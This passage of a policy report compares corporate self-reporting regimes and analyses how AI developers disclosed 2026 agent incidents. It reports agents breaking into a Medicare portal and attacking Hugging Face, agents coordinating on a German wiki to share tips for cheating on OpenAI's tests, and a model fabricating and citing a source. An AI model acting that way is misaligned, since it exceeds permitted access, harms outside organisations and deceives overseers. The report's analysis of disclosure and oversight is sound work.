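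Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, reached the opposite conclusion. He compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it and that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. He found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure, and concluded that agencies could do relatively little to encourage it. However, regulators probably caught many of the comparison companies by inspecting them, so that group would have had an unusually high inspection rate, which could have hidden a real effect of inspections on disclosure.

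### Whether disclosers behave better afterwards

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, concluded that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these companies, and Toffel and Short judged that the companies deserved this relief.

The working-paper version, by Toffel and Short (2008), matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with facilities in the same industry that had not, and that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. After disclosure, the number of abnormal toxic releases, such as those from ruptured tanks, fell by 20% relative to the matched facilities, or by about 0.35 a year from an average of 1.7. Inspections fell by 17%.

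Facilities with clean recent records accounted for most of the improvement. Their releases fell by 23%, while releases from facilities with recent citations showed no statistically significant change. Regulators seem to have recognised the difference, since they inspected facilities with clean records 23% less often after disclosure but did not measurably reduce inspections of the others.

However, the facilities reported these releases themselves, so, as with the paper mills, a change in how honestly they reported could account for part of the fall or hide some of it.

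The drop in inspections also gives a dishonest company a reason to confess to something trivial. Suppose a company with a clean record is hiding a violation that carries a $10 million fine and has a 10% chance of being detected, so its expected fine is $1 million. If disclosing a minor violation cuts its inspections by 23%, and the chance of detection falls in proportion, its expected fine falls by $230,000. Regulators can prevent this by inspecting some disclosers as often as before.

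### Cartels and the race to confess

Competition authorities have had more success getting companies to admit serious offences. A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree on prices or divide up a market. In 1993 the US Justice Department expanded its leniency programme so that the first cartel member to confess before an investigation began would automatically escape criminal charges. Each member then had to worry that another would confess first.

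Nobody can count the cartels that remain secret, so *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examines how the number of discoveries changed over time. If a new policy makes existing cartels easier to detect, discoveries should rise at first. If it also discourages companies from forming new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because there are fewer to find. American cartel cases over a 20-year period followed this pattern. Using a model, Miller estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59%. A later fall in discoveries could also mean that cartels had learned to hide better, so the second estimate depends more on the model.

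Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) avoided the problem of hidden cartels by creating their own in a laboratory. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, participants played competing firms that set prices repeatedly and could agree to keep them high. The researchers varied the rules on fines and reporting:

| Rule | Cartels formed | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fines without leniency | Fewer than with no enforcement | Cartel prices rose |
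| Fines with leniency for those who reported | Fewer still | Surviving cartels became more stable |
| Rewards for those who reported | Participants reported cartels systematically | Prices fell |

Under fines alone, some participants reported a cartel at their own expense to punish a partner who had undercut the agreed price. The threat of this punishment helped hold cartels together. Leniency therefore reduced the number of cartels but did not undo the harm done by those that survived, and prices fell only when reporting earned a reward. However, the participants were volunteers in a simple game, and a real company would also have to weigh its reputation and the lawsuits that might follow a confession.

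A company that hides a leak or a missing vial usually has no partner that could confess first, but its employees know what happened and can report it.

### Employees as a source of reports

If 20 employees know about a hidden incident and each independently has a 2% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If each has a 4% chance, the chance of at least one report rises to 56%. In the earlier example of a $2 million incident, the concealment penalty needed to make reporting cheaper than hiding would then fall from about $4 million to $1.6 million. In practice, employees influence one another, and each may wait for somebody else to act. At Southern Water, nobody used the whistleblowing procedure.

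In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with 17% of detections, auditors with 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, with 7%. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed as a result of speaking out.

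Money seems to offset some of that harm. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, typically 15% to 30%. Health care employees often qualify because the government pays for much of American health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though health care differs in other ways, and its staff may find fraud easier to spot. The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many employees knew about a fraud and stayed silent.

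*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied American court rulings that strengthened or weakened whistleblowers' financial incentives. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and a larger share of the lawsuits ended in settlements. This suggests that the payments did not mainly encourage employees to file weak claims in the hope of a windfall, because that share should have fallen if the extra claims had been mostly worthless.

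Most safety incidents do not involve public money, so a regulator has to pay the reward out of the penalty. American law allows this for vehicle defects, with awards of 10% to 30% of the amount collected when penalties exceed $1 million. In 2021 NHTSA announced its first award, more than $24 million, to a former Hyundai employee whose information led to penalties against Hyundai and Kia over their handling of recalls. At the same rates, the $1.5 million that Cruise paid NHTSA would have produced an award of $150,000 to $450,000, which might not compensate a well-paid engineer for losing a career. Small penalties therefore do little to encourage insiders to report. Some AI statutes now protect insiders against dismissal, but that doesn't make up for the lack of a reward if employers can retaliate in less obvious ways.

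### Aviation's confidential reports

Employees may also keep quiet because they made the mistake themselves. Since the 1970s, American aviation has addressed this by having employees report to a body that cannot punish them. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same error six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped, but United had warned only its own pilots.

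The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety, set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the collection of reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of an unsafe event.
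2. NASA's analysts read it and may contact the reporter for more details.
3. They remove names and other identifying information, and return a dated slip that proves the person filed a report.
4. NASA adds the anonymous account to a public database and alerts the FAA and the industry to hazards.

If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation against the pilot. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed the report within 10 days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names.

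A confidential reporting scheme that protects only honest errors encourages people to report them without excusing deliberate violations. It would cover a technician who had put the wrong label on a vial, but not the Emergent employees who removed hold tags before an inspection. However, the regulator doesn't learn which company to inspect, and because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often a hazard occurs. An industry can learn about its hazards from confidential reports, but operators still need a separate duty to report serious incidents under their own names.

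### Does leniency forgive wrongdoing?

The EPA's phrase "secrecy and amnesty" sums up the main objection to leniency. A company could break the law, profit from it and then confess when it chose, while a competitor that had paid to comply would be worse off. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA guards against this by recovering the economic benefit of the violation and excluding repeat offenders.

Recovering the benefit discourages disclosure of the violations that saved a company the most. Suppose a factory has saved $5 million by not installing a filter, and the gravity part of its fine would be another $5 million. If it discloses, it pays only the $5 million it saved. If it stays silent and has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected cost is only $1 million. Waiving the whole fine would get the factory to disclose but would let it keep the $5 million. To recover the money and still make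 disclosure cheaper than silence, the regulator would have to charge a factory caught after staying silent a total of more than $50 million. With a 25% chance of detection, a total above $20 million would be enough.

Defenders of leniency reply that it works only when firms face a real chance of detection. Kaplow and Shavell's model supports them, since leniency in the model does not lower the average penalty as long as the regulator keeps examining those who stay silent. Short and Toffel's field evidence also supports them but is less conclusive, because regulators did not choose at random which facilities to inspect. No study described here randomly varied inspections while offering every company the same leniency.

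A second experiment by Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2015), *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence*, came closer, and it complicates the reply. When the first participant to report a cartel received immunity, high fines deterred cartels even if the authority had no chance of discovering one itself, because participants feared that their partners would report them. Without leniency, the authority's own chance of detection mattered much more. The threat of exposure can therefore come from people other than inspectors. For a company that acts alone, it would have to come from employees, contractors or customers. If the regulator receives few tips from them, it needs inspections to make its offer of leniency worth taking.

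## How AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI developers had reason to expect that outsiders would expose their incidents. A hacked company, a news agency and independent researchers each revealed incidents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had not yet disclosed. The incidents involved AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks on their own. Developers train and test agents on very large numbers of exercises, many involving the internet. Some agents went beyond their instructions and interfered with other people's websites and systems, often without the developer noticing at the time.

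The best-documented case is an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website, because the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

### The Medicare portal breach

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It also ran an online portal for Medicare statistics. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation, and the agent broke into the portal. The following dates, in Australian time, come mainly from the timeline that Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, compiled from the released documents:

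- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m.: The agent retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. (It was still 18 June in the United States, so some accounts give that date.)
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally.
- 10 September, 2:42 a.m.: OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September, 2:12 p.m.: The agency's staff found the email during a daily check.
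- 15 September: Staff confirmed that the portal had a weakness, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, a national intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.
- 19 September: The office of the minister responsible for Services Australia told the Prime Minister's office.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at a press conference in New York on 24 September, according to *AI-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий портал Австралії та отримав доступ до закритих даних*, an article by the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал (2026).

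### Where the 92 days went

The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect it and at least 29 more to notify Services Australia. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days later. The documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the company may have detected it sooner and waited longer to report it.

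OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of past agent activity, which it began after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in October that the review covered 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. AI systems flagged material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. That volume could reasonably explain the slow detection. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach before August, a penalty for concealment would not have sped up detection, though closer monitoring of its agents might have.

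The volume of data does not explain why OpenAI waited another four weeks after its security team recorded the breach. Lehane accepted that the company should have been "a lot faster". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given a partial explanation in September. According to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, he said the company was trying to be transparent while searching huge logs and working with the organisations affected, and was dealing with the most severe cases first. OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations by then, so a breach that exposed no patient records may have had to wait.

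Those four weeks justify calling the notice late, but they do not prove that OpenAI concealed the breach. OpenAI contacted the agency without being asked and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. To prove intent, an investigator would need further evidence, such as an instruction to hold the email back.

Albanese criticised the way OpenAI gave notice as well as the delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* prefers security inboxes for reports to software suppliers, which may explain the choice, although OpenAI does not appear to have given this as its reason. The procedure suits a researcher who has found a weakness without exploiting it, but OpenAI's agent had already used this one to read government files, and the agency needed to know that more urgently than a routine tip.

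The choice of inbox accounts for only about 36 hours of the nine-day delay within government. Services Australia's staff then took until Tuesday 15 September, including a weekend, to confirm the weakness, and they rated the impact "low". The minister's advisers heard two days later. When one of the minister's staff asked on 19 September, the agency had still not contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute. A quicker email from OpenAI would not have shortened this part of the delay. The government needed a rule on who must be told of such a breach and how soon.

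Services Australia's chief information security officer wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. A breached organisation may have good reason to want this, since it needs time to fix the weakness. But his position means that OpenAI was not solely responsible for the two weeks between its email and the public announcement.

### How much harm the delay did

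OpenAI said the agent obtained aggregated health statistics and internal file names, but that it found no evidence the agent had read patient records. The Australian government said the portal did not process Medicare claims or store patients' personal information, which supports OpenAI's finding. Services Australia also checked its own logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had not reported. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, compared the portal to something behind a fence, whereas the country's most important national security information was in a fortress.

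However, the portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. For at least 29 of them, OpenAI knew about the weakness and Services Australia did not. Anyone else who discovered it then could have used it too, so the delay put more at risk than the data the agent took. Even when a developer judges an incident minor, it may have information that the affected organisation needs immediately.

### Hugging Face disclosed its breach first

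Hugging Face runs a platform that software developers use to store and share code. OpenAI's agents attacked it between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July. It announced this on 21 July, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026).

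OpenAI therefore went public within about a day of making the connection, but took at least four weeks to notify Services Australia. It had less to gain from silence in July because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and others might have traced it to OpenAI. The detection probability *p* in the first section's inequality was much higher for Hugging Face than for a portal whose operator had noticed nothing.

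The date on which OpenAI "knew" of the incident depends on whether it had to know only that its agents had gone rogue or also that they had broken into another company. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called the company's handling of the test "reckless" because it did not take more drastic action after researchers realised that the agents had gone rogue. Those researchers may not have known about the break-in. But a reporting deadline that starts only when a developer has identified the victim would give developers little incentive to investigate early warnings.

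### The German wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits and shared tips for cheating on OpenAI's tests. By June, a site moderator was deleting pages, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. About half of the agents had usernames that suggested a link to OpenAI. Reuters published the findings on 4 September and reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks but kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*, via The Indian Express).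 OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day.

OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. OpenAI regarded the activity as misalignment, its term for a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend. It had described similar behaviour in research on its internal coding agents and in safety notes for an earlier model, according to SiliconANGLE. By contrast, it had treated the Hugging Face case as a conventional security incident, which has an established procedure for notifying victims and the public.

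The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real, since the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for another company. But the wiki also belonged to someone else, and its moderator had to clean up after the agents. One outside researcher called the activity a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. If a developer's own classification determines whether anyone hears about an incident, a milder label can keep it quiet, even if the developer chose that label in good faith. The distinction also doesn't explain why OpenAI took weeks to report the Medicare case, which was plainly an intrusion into another organisation's system.

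The evidence of a deliberate choice is stronger here than in the Medicare case. OpenAI gave a reason for not disclosing the activity, which implies that somebody knew about it and decided not to disclose it. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, but the denial Nolan describes does not cover the executives. The company has not said what it knew or when.

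Even so, a company that withholds information from the public may still report it to a regulator. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. It may have arrived before the Reuters story, while OpenAI was saying nothing publicly. If it arrived afterwards, OpenAI may have sent it only because the story was out, and whether it was late depends on the European deadlines described in the next section.

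After the Hugging Face attack, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had also asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. If OpenAI already knew about the wiki, it withheld information that lawmakers had requested. But Ryan and Casar are not regulators, and openly refusing to answer is different from giving a false answer.

### Other breaches and the missing dates

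Other developers disclosed incidents after the Hugging Face announcement. On 30 July Anthropic announced that three of its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, as Reuters noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Metz and colleagues mention hacks by models from Google DeepMind and Meta but do not date them.

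On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed more cases it had found itself, in which its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and one by the Census Bureau. It said the agents had accessed only public information. The same day, the research lab Transluce announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had also attempted a rudimentary hack of a Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department found no evidence of effects on its website or databases, according to KIOS's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). Transluce also found suspicious activity on other federal and state sites, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

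The table gives the dates in the news reports and official documents cited here. "Not stated" means that they give no date.

| Incident | Date of event | Date the developer knew | Date the developer told the affected party | Date made public | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI's review found it and Albanese announced it |
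| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Not stated, but Hugging Face already knew of the breach | 16 July (breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters | Not stated | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI: RubyGems, a software package repository | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | By 16 September | Third parties |
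| OpenAI: Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 25 September | OpenAI |
| Apparently OpenAI: Department of Education website | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 25 September | Transluce |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Not stated | Not stated | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta: test breach | Months before disclosure | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Meta |
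| Google DeepMind: test breach | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The most important date for judging a developer's conduct is when it learned of the incident, and that date is missing for most of these incidents. Anthropic's announcement came at least three months after its earliest breach. If it discovered the breaches in late July, after the news from OpenAI led it to check its own tests, it was slow to detect them but quick to disclose them. If it had known since April, it disclosed them late. As with Tesla's late crash reports, determining which is true would require the company's internal records.

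The table probably also over-represents incidents that affected outsiders. An agent that edits a public wiki leaves evidence that anyone can find, and an agent that attacks a company may set off that company's alarms. If an agent misbehaves only on its developer's computers, nobody outside will know unless the developer or an employee reports it. A high rate of outside discovery for website incidents therefore doesn't show how many internal incidents remain unreported.

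### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

After confirming the wiki episode, OpenAI said its disclosure practices needed to "expand", according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. The company added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, although The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had already signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting serious incidents. On 16 September, OpenAI published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of earlier cases.

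Any employee can now flag a possible incident. The company's safety and alignment teams then investigate what happened and whether it affected anyone outside OpenAI, and decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Type of case | OpenAI's target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure with little further work | Within six business days |
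| Needs a minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Complex, including cases where OpenAI may have to notify a third party | No fixed time |

The new framework should speed up the release of routine cases. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to the documentation for a new model. In one of the six cases, from October 2025, a model under test could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that file as its source. The public learned of this about 11 months later. Under the framework, OpenAI aims to publish a case even if it cannot yet fully explain the behaviour.

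The deadlines are weakest for the most serious cases. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been classed as a complex investigation involving third parties, a category with no fixed time limit. The Medicare breach would probably have been classed the same way. Australian officials were unsure, and one of the minister's staff asked on 18 September whether the six-day or 12-day target applied to the breach. If the 12-day target had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed Services Australia.

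The targets also concern publication, but an organisation with a weakness in its system needs private notice first. Lehane said in October that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. He was responding to Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, who had asked AI companies to share incident details at once. Lehane did not commit to a deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

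He reasonably argued for flexibility on the grounds that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know immediately. A developer can satisfy both by sending a short warning first and a fuller account later, as US rules required for some driverless-car crashes in 2023. The drawback of tying the deadline to confidence is that the developer decides when it is confident. The 21-day deadline in the EPA's Audit Policy avoids this because it applies even if the company does not yet feel sure.

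OpenAI also decides which cases to publish, and it faces no fine for missing its own targets. It described the six reports as an initial set that did not cover every known case or show how often misalignment occurs. As with self-reported violations in other industries, outsiders therefore can't use the number of reports to judge whether OpenAI's agents are becoming safer. For cases in its continuing review, OpenAI lets the affected organisations choose whether to be named and publishes a general account if they decline. Leaving out names protects victims from unwanted attention but makes the account harder for outsiders to check.

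### Questions from Congress

Several American lawmakers demanded more information in September. On 9 September Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, asked OpenAI for records about its agents' activities. He also raised reports that the company had limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face breach. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had investigated the breach, but Solender and Curi describe the investigation as incomplete and limited in scope.

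Hawley opened an investigation the next day as chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He sent OpenAI 16 questions, asked for a wide range of documents and set a deadline of 1 October. He complained that OpenAI's report on the breach had "redacted many important details". Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the safety and risks of its models. In the reply to the senators quoted in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026), OpenAI said it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, but did not address the redactions.

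Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that detailed human supervision of agents is often impossible because agents work so quickly and in such numbers, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. He called for more public information about incidents and about how well safeguards work, and several senators supported him. Hawley wanted developers to be liable for harm, as manufacturers of faulty products are. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

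The congressional inquiries do not appear to have produced any published findings by the start of December 2026, and it is unclear whether OpenAI answered all of Hawley's questions. A California inquiry had more legal force because it used a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the subpoena on the day of the hearing as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and others. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

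Congress may soon use the same power. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will control committee subpoenas from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Ryan had promised hearings if his party won the House. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and his Democratic successor will decide whether to continue his investigation.

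## What AI laws require after a serious incident

Congress and California's attorney general have asked OpenAI for records of its agents' break-ins. Whether OpenAI had to report those break-ins without being asked depends on what the law counts as an incident. The European Union's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a public authority. But these four laws probably would not have covered most of the incidents that came to light in 2026.

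### Who has to report

The AI Act's reporting duty applies to companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* requires these companies to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities.

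The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't set a deadline in days. A voluntary code of practice does, and Article 55 lets companies rely on the code to show that they comply. Missing one of the code's deadlines is not in itself an offence, but it would make it harder for a company to argue that its report was prompt. OpenAI signed the code in 2025.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's law was originally broader. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed wide duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned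 it with California's. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's main definitions almost word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which Illinois's governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft.

All three states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but the fines for not reporting apply only to "large" developers. A developer is large if its revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but face no civil penalty under it.

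### What counts as an incident

The law firm Steptoe summarises the European definition in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). A serious incident is one in which a model directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
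- serious harm to property or the environment.

The three American states use the term "critical safety incident", which also has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury (weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model);
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
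- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

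The first three parts of the American definition apply only after someone has been harmed. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and hurt nobody with them, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. If an agent, on its own initiative, carried out a cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage but injured no one, the attack would probably fall below the threshold too. Only the part about deception can require a report before any harm occurs, and it covers only deception of the developer.

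The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was meant to give more warning than the amended law. Its definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and the theft or escape of a model's weights, if either event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments replaced that definition with California's.

Europe's code of practice asks companies to pay attention to near misses but doesn't make them report each one. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article for the compliance consultancy Future Prep, points out that the code mentions near misses three times and the Act never does. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify their models' risks, and a near miss can require them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model.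 The AI Office would usually learn of a near miss later and indirectly, if at all.

### The four laws side by side

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California |
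| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
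| Access powers | Commission can demand documents and test the model | REPORTS REQUIRED, NO RIGHT TO INSPECT | REPORTS REQUIRED, NO RIGHT TO INSPECT | REPORTS REQUIRED, NO RIGHT TO INSPECT; a private auditor gets access from 2028 |
| False or misleading statements | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests | Banned if material and about catastrophic risk, its management or (for large developers) their safety frameworks | As in California | As in California |
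| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protection | EU whistleblower directive | Staff who handle the risk of critical incidents; general law for others | None in the Act; general labour law applies | Staff who handle the risk of critical incidents; general law for others |
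| Start date | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for incident reports, 2028 for audits |

### When the deadline starts

Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The event that starts the reporting period may matter as much as its length. California's SB 53 counts the 15 days from "discovering" the incident but does not define that word. A developer could argue that it had at first discovered only some odd log entries, and did not discover the incident itself until its investigation ended weeks later.

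That argument is harder to make in New York and Illinois, where deadlines start when a developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. This trigger resembles the one in the EPA's Audit Policy and is stricter than OpenAI's practice of waiting until it is "confident".

The European code's deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm. A company must report within two days if its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten days of a death, and within 15 days of serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Each deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if the link between the model and the harm is only reasonably likely. It must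 then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The states do not require such updates, though a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one. Even a mandatory update did not correct Cruise's first crash report, so an optional one is unlikely to correct many misleading reports. New York's new office could require updates without new legislation, because the RAISE Act lets it consider further reporting requirements, including for information that emerges after an incident.

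### What the regulators can check

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a company to hand over the technical documents the Act makes it keep, and any other information needed to assess whether it complies. Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and ask for access through the software interface that customers use or by deeper technical means, including the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These three articles don't let officials enter a developer's offices, but the AI Office could test what a company reports, such as a claim that its model could not have broken into a certain kind of website.

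Article 101 allows fines for ignoring these requests or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking the Act's main duties. The Commission only has to show that the company acted negligently, not that it intended to deceive. This is an easier test than prosecutors faced in the Davis-Besse case.

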